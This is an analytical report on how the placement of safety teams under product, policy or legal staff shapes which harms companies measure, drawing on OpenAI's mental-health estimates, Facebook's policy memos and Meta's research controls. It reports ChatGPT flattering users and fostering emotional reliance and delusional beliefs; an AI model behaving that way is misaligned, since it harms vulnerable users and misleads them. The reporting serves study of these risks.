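OpenAI knew less about users who had more serious problems than being flattered. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of mental distress.

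OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT had already surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A high usage figure can therefore include the people who are doing worst, though the finding doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or unwell people may simply use a chatbot more.

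OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the company's first published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious trouble. Staff wrote detailed guides to recognizing these signs in conversations, asked clinicians to check the guides, and used them to classify a sample of real conversations. The numbers of people in the table are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure the Times used.

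| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, which also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 healthy users, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of nearly 0.05%, most of the figure for psychosis and mania. The classifier could also miss people who hide their distress. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved.

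The figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been ill or suicidal without it, and some may have received good advice. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who did not use it or who used a different version. Some mental-health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

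OpenAI also tested whether its latest update, released on 3 October, gave better answers. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and some of them compared over 1,800 answers from different models. They found that the update gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

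The automated tests showed a much larger improvement. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 93% for the October version in the mental-health test, and from 51% to 98% in the emotional-reliance test. But OpenAI had built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. The clinicians' comparison is probably a better guide to the size of the improvement, although its baseline was an older model.

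The most lasting change was to the launch review. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. They give the company a repeated measurement, which is one of the requirements for a tracked risk. But neither the addendum nor the GPT-5 system card gives a score at which OpenAI would delay a launch.

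### Growth targets and new tests after October 2025

OpenAI kept its growth targets. In the same month that it published its estimates, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Shortly before, Altman had said that the company had reduced the serious mental-health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

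This is the situation that Holmström and Milgrom described, except that OpenAI had measurements of both engagement and emotional reliance, so managers now had a way to detect the harm. The goal for daily users had a number and a deadline, but the company has published no comparable goal for reducing reliance. There is no evidence that the memo made the model less safe.

OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, roughly 100,000 people by the estimate of Fortune (2026), still chose it every day, and many protested that newer models seemed cold. A product team that follows satisfaction scores would count these complaints against the newer, safer models, even though some may have come from the people those models were meant to protect.

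The new tests became routine, and in November 2025 OpenAI reported them as part of the safety review for GPT-5.1. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about the tests' contents beyond the category names. In September 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that outsiders can use (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It developed them with more than 80 mental-health experts to cover everyday problems such as stress and difficult relationships, because most earlier tests had focused on emergencies.

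Outside tests have found both progress and remaining problems. Transluce, an independent research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. It reported in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled when a user brought up suicide through a story or roleplay. In October, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. The alert feature existed but didn't work as the company had promised. Testing the model's answers would not have revealed this, because the failure was in another part of the product.

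### What safety staff say about working with product teams

OpenAI is a single company under unusual public attention. Interview studies cover many more companies, though in less depth. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people focused on responsible AI. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses or work closely with those who do. Five of the 17 were university researchers.

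People in these studies describe something close to the multitask argument. Rakova and colleagues interviewed staff in product teams, who often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, even when those figures had little to do with it. Some thought misleading measures were a greater threat than having none. Eleven of the 26 interviewees volunteered for responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and some of them didn't know how to mention it in a performance review.

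An intern in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* was asked to find out whether slowing down parts of a platform would make it safer. The company would accept a loss of engagement only if the team could show that doing nothing would cost more money. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship. The company could measure lost engagement within days, but the team had to predict the harm. Other participants in the study spent their time trying to invent a measure of fairness because nobody would act without one. Engineers asked them whether a score of 80% or 85% would be good enough, and often there was no clear answer.

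Another common complaint was that product teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when any large change would delay the launch. Of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 said testing began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. One tester recalled a boss hinting, five days into an exercise, that the testers should let the defenders win because it would save trouble later. Another team found a way to pause the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system, and managers angrily ordered them to stop the attacks.

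Reorganisations make ethics work harder because staff depend on personal relationships, which they have to rebuild when a company rearranges its teams. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find people who knew what the company had already tried. The same could happen at OpenAI, which has made many changes, including merging safety and research in 2026.

Working closely with developers also has a drawback. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model become less creative, looking for the faults they would expect from that training and missing others. Ren and colleagues still recommend involving red teamers throughout development, because early findings are easier to act on.

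None of these studies compared similar teams inside and outside product departments, and the participants were not a random sample. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk, and people with the most damaging stories may have been the least free to do so. The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist, but they can't show how common the pressures are or whether a central team would escape them.

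### Microsoft and Meta break up central teams

Two large companies have moved responsible-AI work from central teams towards product teams. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, which colleagues often found too abstract to use. The team had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023, during a much larger round of job cuts, Platformer reported.

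John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president for AI, told the team in 2022 that senior executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly. He said the team's work was moving into the product teams rather than disappearing. After the final layoffs, Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI over the previous six years. The central office still wrote the rules, but the company had lost the group that helped designers apply them.

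In one of its last projects, the team warned that an image generator for Bing could damage artists' livelihoods by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft had launched the tool in test countries without that safeguard, while the company said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. An A/B test of Bing users would not have detected this harm, because it falls on artists who may never use Bing.

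The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its central Responsible AI team. Meta said it wanted these staff closer to the development of its core products and would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI.

Both companies gave the usual argument for embedding, but neither has published figures that would let outsiders check whether it worked, such as how many risks staff identified before and after the move, or how often a product team changed its plans because of a risk they identified. The moves also came during layoffs and a race to release chatbots. If either company tracked fewer risks afterwards, having fewer staff could be the reason.

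### Meta automates its product risk reviews

A company can embed safety staff in a product team, but it can also give the team the review itself. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Until then, specialists usually had to approve a new feature before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its plans and usually gets an immediate decision from software, which lists the risks and the conditions the team must meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

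Meta said the change would simplify decisions and automate only low-risk ones, and that people would still examine new and complex problems. Much of a large company's review work is repetitive, and software can apply a clear rule consistently to many small changes, which leaves specialists more time for difficult cases. However, the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

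The main weakness is the questionnaire, because the software relies on the product team's answers. A team won't describe a risk it hasn't thought of, and a team that wants to launch soon has a reason to describe its feature as routine. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that companies do not judge product managers and engineers mainly on privacy, and that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

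Meta could measure how often its software misses serious risks by having specialists review a random sample of the automated cases, without seeing the software's decisions, and counting the serious risks that only the specialists found. Suppose the software approves 10,000 changes a year and specialists re-examine 500 of them. If they find a serious missed risk in five, the best estimate for the whole year is about 100 changes with such a risk. Meta would also need to do this for its chatbots, whose content rules led to public controversy and legal trouble later in 2025.

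### Early influence and usage data

The case for embedding is still strong. Participants in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had their best experiences when product teams consulted them while an idea was still taking shape. A change that may take an afternoon at that stage may take a month if it is suggested a week before launch. Several participants also described cases in which the right answer was not to use AI for a feature, and it is much easier to persuade a team of that before it has built anything.

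Embedded staff can also run experiments that other researchers can't run on their own, such as Instagram's comparison of users with and without its safety features and OpenAI's live tests for sycophancy. A researcher in a separate laboratory could design the same studies but would need the product team to change what thousands of people see.

A company could use the same method for emotional reliance. Suppose it tests a warmer version of its chatbot on one group of users and keeps the old one for another. After three months, daily use is 4% higher in the first group, but 2% of that group report seeing less of their friends, compared with 1.5% of the second. If the company gives the warmer version to 100 million people, about 500,000 more of them would report withdrawing from friends. The product manager would see both results together. Unless the company had decided before the test how much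 withdrawal it would accept, the manager would have to choose between higher use and less withdrawal, with a growth target to meet.

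## What happens when safety reports to the people who deal with governments?

The job of public policy staff is to keep governments from regulating, investigating or banning the company in ways that hurt it. A safety team that reports to them doesn't have to meet the product team's growth targets, such as daily users, but if it measures a harm, a minister or senator could use the finding against the company. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, is the best-documented case because employees leaked internal papers and a congressional committee obtained many more.

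### One head for rules and lobbying

In 2020 Joel Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's White House, was Facebook's head of global policy. His organisation included both the content policy staff, who wrote the rules for users, and the public policy staff. Job titles did not always distinguish the two groups. Brian Fishman was responsible for the rules on terrorist and hate groups, but he said in the House January 6th Committee's *Interview of Brian Fishman* (2022) that his most formal title was director of public policy.

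The engineers and data scientists who built safety measures worked in separate "integrity" teams under Guy Rosen. But according to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft report by the committee's staff, Kaplan's public policy staff reviewed changes to Facebook's rules and products for "defensibility" and "legitimacy", which meant political and public-relations risk. The policy staff also had final approval over the work of Civic Integrity, the team that prepared for elections.

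The problem was visible by December 2016, when Facebook had found dozens of pages that spread false news before that year's presidential election. Nearly all were run from abroad to make money, and most leaned right. Kaplan objected that removing all of them would "disproportionately affect conservatives", according to the Anchorage Daily News' *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020). A content team judging only whether the pages had broken a rule would have had no reason to consider the political effect of removing them.

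### The December 2020 memo

The fullest insider account of this arrangement is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that Tom Cunningham posted for colleagues in December 2020 as he left the company. Cunningham, an economist, had been a research scientist there since 2015. He wrote that political considerations routinely influenced content decisions. By his account, the communications and public policy teams gave their views on enforcement, new rules and algorithm design, and often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors.

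Several of his examples were about false news. Facebook reduced the reach of "repeat offenders", pages that kept sharing posts its outside fact-checkers had rated false. In early 2020 public policy staff challenged several of these labels, mostly for large conservative publishers such as Breitbart and PragerU. In one challenge, staff described a publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain publicly about bias.

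In another case, a 2019 video claimed that abortion is never medically necessary, and a fact-checker rated it false. Republican senators complained, and Facebook exempted the video under a draft rule that, as far as Cunningham knew, it never released. The fact-checkers' network later upheld the rating but found that the fact-checker should have disclosed its authors' links to advocacy groups.

Cunningham also described a case in India, where the head of public policy opposed designating a politician a "dangerous individual" for hate speech. A Facebook spokesman confirmed that she had warned of political fallout but said this was not the only reason the politician stayed on the platform. In July 2020, reviewers vetoed changes to how Facebook recommended groups because some political figures would lose part of their audience and might accuse the company of bias during the election.

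Cunningham proposed a firewall like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business staff. Public policy staff would maintain relationships with governments and explain Facebook's decisions to them, but other people would make the decisions. The usual defence of the existing system was that public policy staff supplied translation, local political context and advice on regulatory risk. Cunningham replied that an independent team could supply the first two and also advise on complying with the law.

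One of Cunningham's colleagues worried that the proposal could hasten Facebook's demise, since angry governments can tax a company, ban it or break it up. Another thought he was ignoring free speech, and that a company more confident in its own judgements would remove more of what people wanted to say. Cunningham agreed that this was a hard trade-off and admitted that his argument might not be fully coherent.

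### How much the memo proves

The memo is good evidence that public policy staff intervened and that fear of political reaction was sometimes the stated reason. It can't show how often this happened, because Cunningham chose examples that supported his case and gave no count of the decisions that public policy staff reviewed and left unchanged.

The large share of conservative publishers is also hard to interpret. If most repeat offenders were conservative, most challenges would concern conservatives even if the staff were impartial. Researchers at MIT and Yale found a possible example on Twitter, where Republican users were much more likely to be suspended but had also shared misinformation at a substantially higher rate, according to Gizmodo.

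Most of the memo's examples concern harms that Facebook had already noticed. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* also quotes Cunningham's farewell note, which deals more directly with measurement. By his count, Facebook had weakened or killed a dozen plans for judging posts by objective standards of quality, partly because the measures would affect the two political sides unequally and partly because staff could not present them as measures of what users wanted. Cunningham told the committee that after Mark Zuckerberg's 2019 speech on free expression, managers had told employees to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality".

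### Other employees' warnings

Others agreed with Cunningham. In June 2020 Kaushik Iyer, an engineering director who worked on civic integrity, recommended splitting the policy organisation because its members had to apply the company's principles on speech consistently while also anticipating how governments would react. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had publicly made a similar criticism a month earlier. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Civic Integrity, agreed that the organisation should be split, and Rosen later rebuked him, saying that a leader should not talk that way.

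A researcher who resigned in the second half of 2020 wrote that decision-makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" well-researched safety measures, often because they feared how the public and policy staff would react. The note appears in Cunningham's memo, in the committee's draft and in *Joel Kaplan’s Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban*, a BuzzFeed News article. Because all three repeat the same note, they should count as one person's account.

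Senior executives knew about the complaints, but Facebook kept the policy organization together. Talking points for Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, at a meeting of integrity staff that September included a warning about "continued requests to 'break up' the policy org".

### The break-up of Civic Integrity

Before the 2020 election, Chakrabarti's team developed 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of harmful content. One limited how many people a user could invite to a group each day. Many also slowed Facebook's growth, so the team clashed with product managers as well as public policy staff.

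On 2 December 2020, a month after the election, Rosen announced that Facebook would divide Civic Integrity's work among separate teams. Facebook said it wanted to spread the team's lessons through the rest of the company. Frances Haugen, who leaked documents the following year, believed the break-up weakened safety work at a critical time.

The evidence on motive is mixed. The committee's draft says the reorganisation had been planned for months and that Chakrabarti had commented on the proposals, which makes a sudden act of retaliation less likely. But Rosen had told Chakrabarti in a performance review that he needed "zero drama" in his dealings with other teams, which Chakrabarti took as an attempt to discourage dissent. Fishman had heard complaints that Civic Integrity did not consult other teams enough. He thought having its own engineers gave it less reason to collaborate, but he stressed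 that he was repeating hearsay.

Meanwhile, Facebook groups were spreading the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election. The first "Stop the Steal" group gained more than 360,000 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it. By the end of November users had created 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them. Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study false claims about the result. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

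This is the clearest example in the Facebook record of an executive declining to measure a harm because of what the company might then have to do about it. The account comes from criticism of Rosen that Chakrabarti sent to human resources in January 2021, after the two had fallen out, so it gives only one side. However, Fishman recalled that the company did not take up the proposal before rioters attacked the Capitol on 6 January.

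The refusal also came from outside Kaplan's organisation, from Rosen, who ran integrity. He reportedly objected to creating an obligation to act, which would worry a manager in almost any department. A firewall between content policy and public policy would not necessarily have changed his answer.

Facebook staff regularly counted views of the most widely seen posts that falsely claimed election fraud, and the counts reached tens of millions. They did this for "situational awareness", because Facebook had no rule against such claims. Facebook would not have acted on any count, however high, so the false claims were not a tracked risk.

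### Facebook's replies

*Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (The New York Times, 2021) reports that Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice-president of policy and global affairs, answered Haugen in a memo to staff in October 2021. Clegg defended the decision to relax the emergency measures. He wrote that the measures had also restricted a lot of normal content, and that the company had removed them only when its data showed a return to more normal conditions. Facebook kept some until February 2021 and made others permanent.

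The committee's investigators found partial support for this. Facebook's figures showed that violent incitement had fallen to its pre-election level by early December. But the company brought back many of the emergency measures after the attack, and it had not designed those figures to show how false claims of fraud were drawing people into a movement.

Senators later asked whether possible political repercussions ever affected Facebook's treatment of repeat offenders. Meta (2023) replied that its policies governed these decisions and that it tried to keep them objective, but did not answer yes or no. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of its decisions, recommended a partial version of Cunningham's firewall, in which the team running cross-check, a system of extra review for posts by prominent users, would not report to public policy or government relations staff.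 Meta said it was implementing that recommendation "in part".

### Twitter's separate teams

One of Cunningham's colleagues pointed out in a comment on his memo that Twitter put public policy and content policy in separate reporting chains. But *Written Statement of Vijaya Gadde* (Gadde, 2023) lists trust and safety and public policy among the "distinct teams" that reported to her as Twitter's chief legal officer, a job she held from 2018 to October 2022. The people who wrote the rules did not answer to the head of lobbying, but both groups answered to Gadde.

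Despite this separation, political fear still affected Twitter's decisions. In autumn 2020, after President Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by", Twitter's Safety Policy team drafted a rule against coded calls for violence. Engineers built a program that collected hundreds of examples. Del Harvey, the vice-president for trust and safety, objected that "locked and loaded", a phrase in many of them, could refer to self-defence. The team replied that only a minority of the examples clearly did, but this did not persuade her.

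A former employee testified that Twitter approved the rule only on 6 January, during the attack. Twitter had told the committee that the rule was already in its guidance for moderators in November. The investigators concluded that Twitter avoided such rules partly because they would affect Trump's supporters more than other users.

The comparison shows that separate chains of management are not enough to protect safety work from politics. It can't show whether they help a little, because Twitter was a much smaller company with different managers, and its executives enjoyed being Trump's favourite platform. Twitter also never entirely separated the management of its rule-writing team from that of its lobbyists, so the comparison doesn't fully test Cunningham's proposal.

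Even that might not have been enough at Facebook, because Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made some of the hardest decisions himself. In May 2020, Trump posted that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Kaplan prepared options for Zuckerberg, who spoke to Trump by phone and left the post up. Several former employees told the committee that Zuckerberg was happy with Kaplan's role, and that criticism of Kaplan drew attention away from Zuckerberg, who was responsible.

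### Testing and research beside policy at AI companies

AI companies have placed some technical work near their policy staff. Fortune reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team was on the policy side under co-founder Jack Clark, while the other safety teams were under technical managers. Clark has since taken the team with him to the Anthropic Institute, which is separate from the company's lobbying team.

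Facebook's public policy staff could block changes that would anger politicians, whereas part of the Frontier Red Team's job is to publicise dangers. A frightening result about cyberattacks can help Anthropic argue for the regulation it favours. The team may therefore feel pressure to study the dangers that interest officials, and a policy department would have less use for a finding that embarrassed only Anthropic.

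OpenAI's economic research, which chief economist Ronnie Chatterji took over in 2024, raises the opposite concern. Tom Cunningham, who wrote the Facebook memo, had already joined the company. His résumé lists data science at OpenAI from 2023 and economic research from 2024, including work on AI's short- and long-term effects on the economy.

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and now works at METR, which measures what AI models can do. That December, WIRED reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message about a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's unofficial advocacy arm. Other people familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms.

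Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal message, writing that the company should still discuss hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, also had to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions. A spokesperson told WIRED that the economics team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption, and that OpenAI had expanded it.

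Kwon's position is reasonable, since a company that expects its product to eliminate jobs should do more than publish a paper about it. But the position could discourage research on problems that the company can't solve. Suppose OpenAI's economists found that chatbots were cutting the number of junior office jobs in several cities. Any remedy would probably require governments to pay for retraining or unemployment benefits. If the economists had to wait for a solution before publishing, the officials best placed to deal with the problem would learn about it later.

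It isn't clear how far this happened. Cunningham and Chatterji co-wrote research that OpenAI published on how people use ChatGPT, but patterns of use are a less awkward subject than lost jobs. Nobody has published a list of studies that the team proposed and managers rejected. Cunningham's accounts of Facebook and OpenAI are also not independent. Someone who had seen political pressure at one company might recognise it sooner at the next, or might overestimate it where it was weak.

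### The case for working beside policy staff

Safety staff need some of what public policy staff know. A moderator in California may not recognise a coded insult in a Kenyan election or know that a local court has just ruled on the subject. Fishman's job included visiting members of Congress with public policy colleagues and talking to charities. By his account, when he arrived in 2016, his small team of specialists had to respond to each new terrorist attack itself, which distracted it from long-term work. The policy organisation then set up a strategic response team to coordinate crises, and Facebook became much better at handling them, though in his view never really good.

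A safety team that already works with the right officials may also hear about a threat sooner, although it can't control what they share. The social media companies had close contact with law enforcement on election day in 2020, but the committee's investigators found little sign that officials had warned them about 6 January.

AI companies have another reason to work with governments, which hold some of the knowledge that safety tests require. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, on a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. A company's researchers can't easily judge whether an answer reveals a secret that they aren't allowed to know. Staff who can negotiate with such an agency make this kind of test possible.

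Policy staff can also turn a finding into a rule. In August 2020, Facebook researchers warned that harmful political groups were growing faster than the company's systems could handle, and proposed reviewing the riskiest groups by hand. Much of the worrying content broke no written rule, so the reviewers needed a partner in the policy organisation. By December, the reviews had led Facebook to remove 400 groups whose posts had received more than a billion views.

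A company can get all of these benefits without having policy staff manage the safety team. If they had reported to a head of research, Fishman's specialists could still have visited Congress, and Anthropic's could still have worked with the nuclear agency. A shared manager may make cooperation quicker, but also has the power to stop a study.

### Harms that would embarrass the company before officials

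Officials can draw a company's attention to a harm as well as away from it. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Facebook invested heavily in finding foreign networks of fake accounts. It made no similar effort to find deceptive campaigns by domestic groups, which could include political parties. In early 2020 its staff rated the risk from these campaigns "very high" because the company "was doing nothing to address it". Foreign networks may have been easier to define, since fake accounts break a clear rule. But acting against them carried little political risk in Washington, while studying domestic campaigns might have led Facebook to name the people who regulate it.

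A second group of harms becomes awkward to measure because they are more common among one political party's supporters than another's. Suppose supporters of two parties each share 10,000 news links, and 400 of the first party's links are false but only 100 of the second's. A perfect detector would remove all 500 false links, and politicians from the first party could truthfully say that the company had removed four times as many of their supporters' links. To make the totals equal without removing true stories, the company would have to leave 300 false ones up. The company could avoid the argument by never counting false links by party, or by measuring only whether users like what they see.

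Cunningham described Facebook's policy team as preferring "fairness in outcome" to "fairness in decision-making". An AI company would face the same choice if it tested its chatbot for political bias and found that correcting the answers would anger one party.

Some embarrassing figures exist inside a company but never reach officials. In September 2020 a Facebook data scientist estimated how well the company's software detected hate speech. When the software was set so that 95% of the posts it removed had broken the rules, it caught only about 1% of all hate speech. If Facebook had set it to catch 10%, more than three-quarters of the removed posts would not have broken the rules. The estimate was useful to engineers, who could show doubtful posts to fewer people instead of deleting them, but it would have been very damaging at a Senate hearing. Political risk seems more likely to have affected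 whether Facebook published the estimate than whether staff made it, because they had already done the work.

Meta's published figures can leave similar gaps. Senators asked whether the company could estimate how common rule-breaking content was, by country and type of violation. Meta replied that the figures it already published were the most useful and that more detailed ones might be less accurate. Small samples do give less accurate estimates, but a larger sample would solve this. Even a rough figure for a country with ongoing ethnic violence could be more useful than a precise one for the whole world. It might also embarrass that country's government or give it a reason to threaten the company.

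For AI companies, the most vulnerable subjects are probably those on which officials want reassurance and the company has no easy remedy, such as job losses, political bias and harm to children. Tests for biological weapons are less vulnerable because officials already expect some danger, and a company can present a worrying result together with the safeguard it has built.

A company could check whether this is happening by keeping a record of every study its safety staff propose, who approved or rejected it, and why. It could also let public policy staff comment on when and how to announce a result, but have a research head decide whether to run the study. If the policy staff then objected to a survey of job losses because a Senate hearing was three weeks away, the survey could still begin on time, and the record would show who had asked to delay it.

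## What happens when lawyers and compliance staff run safety work?

A record of the studies that a company's managers rejected could end up in court. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Anyone who sues over a harm may obtain a study that found it, emails about that study, or a note explaining why the company didn't run a study. A lawyer whose job is to limit what the company pays has a reason to want fewer such documents. The law can also lead to more of them, because a company may have to measure a harm to comply with a statute or settle a case.

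Lawyers can influence a safety team without managing it. Twitter's trust and safety team reported to the chief legal officer, but most of the evidence here comes from Meta and OpenAI, where lawyers review or oversee other people's work. We can therefore learn more from this evidence about legal control over safety work than about putting a team in the legal department.

### When a study becomes evidence

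Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that a new feature harms teenagers, and a study that would settle the question costs $1 million. The amounts in this example include only the company's own costs, not the harm to the teenagers.

| Choice | Cost if the feature is harmful | Expected cost, including any study |
|---|---|---|
| Run no study | $100 million in damages | $30 million |
| Run the study and fix any harm it finds | $60 million in lost revenue and $20 million in damages | $25 million |
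| Run the study and change nothing | $300 million in damages, because the company knew | $91 million |

Running the study and fixing the feature costs the least. But a lawyer who expects product managers to refuse the fix will advise against the study, because the expected cost is $30 million without it and $91 million with it. A product team's growth target can therefore discourage measurement in a department that has no such target. If juries punished companies for deliberately choosing not to investigate, skipping the study would cost more and the lawyer's advice might change.

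### Meta's research on virtual reality

Jason Sattizahn, who studied user safety at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that the company tightened its control over research after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Researchers studying sensitive subjects, such as young people, needed an assigned legal partner to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. By his account, Meta restricted topics, questions and methods, softened or removed findings, and had some recordings and notes destroyed. He also said it had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

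In 2022 Sattizahn moved to Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets. In his first studies there, for which he gave no sample sizes, 44% of users reported harm in the previous three weeks. The most common harm was rudeness, at 39%, so the total is a poor guide to serious harm. But 14% reported physical sexual advances, and 23% of women reported verbal ones, compared with 9% of men. Harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men.

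Sattizahn said that after these studies, Meta removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Without such questions, a company can't track those harms. The ethics workers interviewed at other companies described narrowing their own requests in advance, whereas Sattizahn described Meta seeing a result and then preventing staff from measuring it again.

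In his most serious allegation, Sattizahn said his team found that underage users in Germany had faced demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta demanded he erase the evidence. Meta had resumed headset sales in Germany in 2022 after a two-year ban over its handling of user data.

Five other current and former employees supported the disclosure. They alleged that Meta's lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability" about how its VR products affected young users, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Senators then asked Meta for its procedures for reviewing research proposals (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025).

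Meta denied the allegations. Its spokesperson Dani Lever said the whistleblowers had picked examples "to fit a predetermined and false narrative", according to TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. She said the company had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people. The approvals are evidence against a general ban on such research, but they don't rebut the allegation about deleted questions, because Meta could approve a study and still control what researchers asked.

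Lawyers can also have good reasons to restrict research on children. US law limits the data companies may collect from children under 13, and a recording of a child describing abuse needs careful handling. To judge whether Meta's lawyers were protecting children or the company, an outsider would need to see the proposed questions, the edits and the reasons for them.

### Judges disagree about the lawyers' messages

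Some of that material has reached the courts. Privilege normally keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence, except when the client seeks legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied this exception to four documents about research on teenagers in an order dated 23 October 2025 in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

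The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced many lawsuits over young users' mental health. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation researchers had planned to give Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. The advice may therefore have affected what Meta's decision-makers learned, as well as what outsiders could obtain.

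Williams found only "probable cause", a much lower standard than proof. She wrote that the court had not decided whether Meta acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". Even if that is true, a study that lawyers blocked at the proposal stage would have produced no findings to delete.

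In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn the order. It held that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026), which is a weaker endorsement than finding that she was right. In January, a federal judge in California had decided that the crime-fraud exception did not cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026).

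In May a federal magistrate, Peter Kang, also kept an employee's messages with Meta's lawyers private. The lawyers had urged the company to alter a slide deck, and Kang ordered Meta to produce the original version, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Editing a document may thus give a company little protection. A cautious lawyer would have more success by stopping the study earlier, which would make the harm harder to track.

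### Internal research in the 2026 trials

In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico decided against Meta in the same week. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman sued Meta and Google, saying she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded $6 million, and a judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The New Mexico jury awarded $375 million, according to Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear* (2026).

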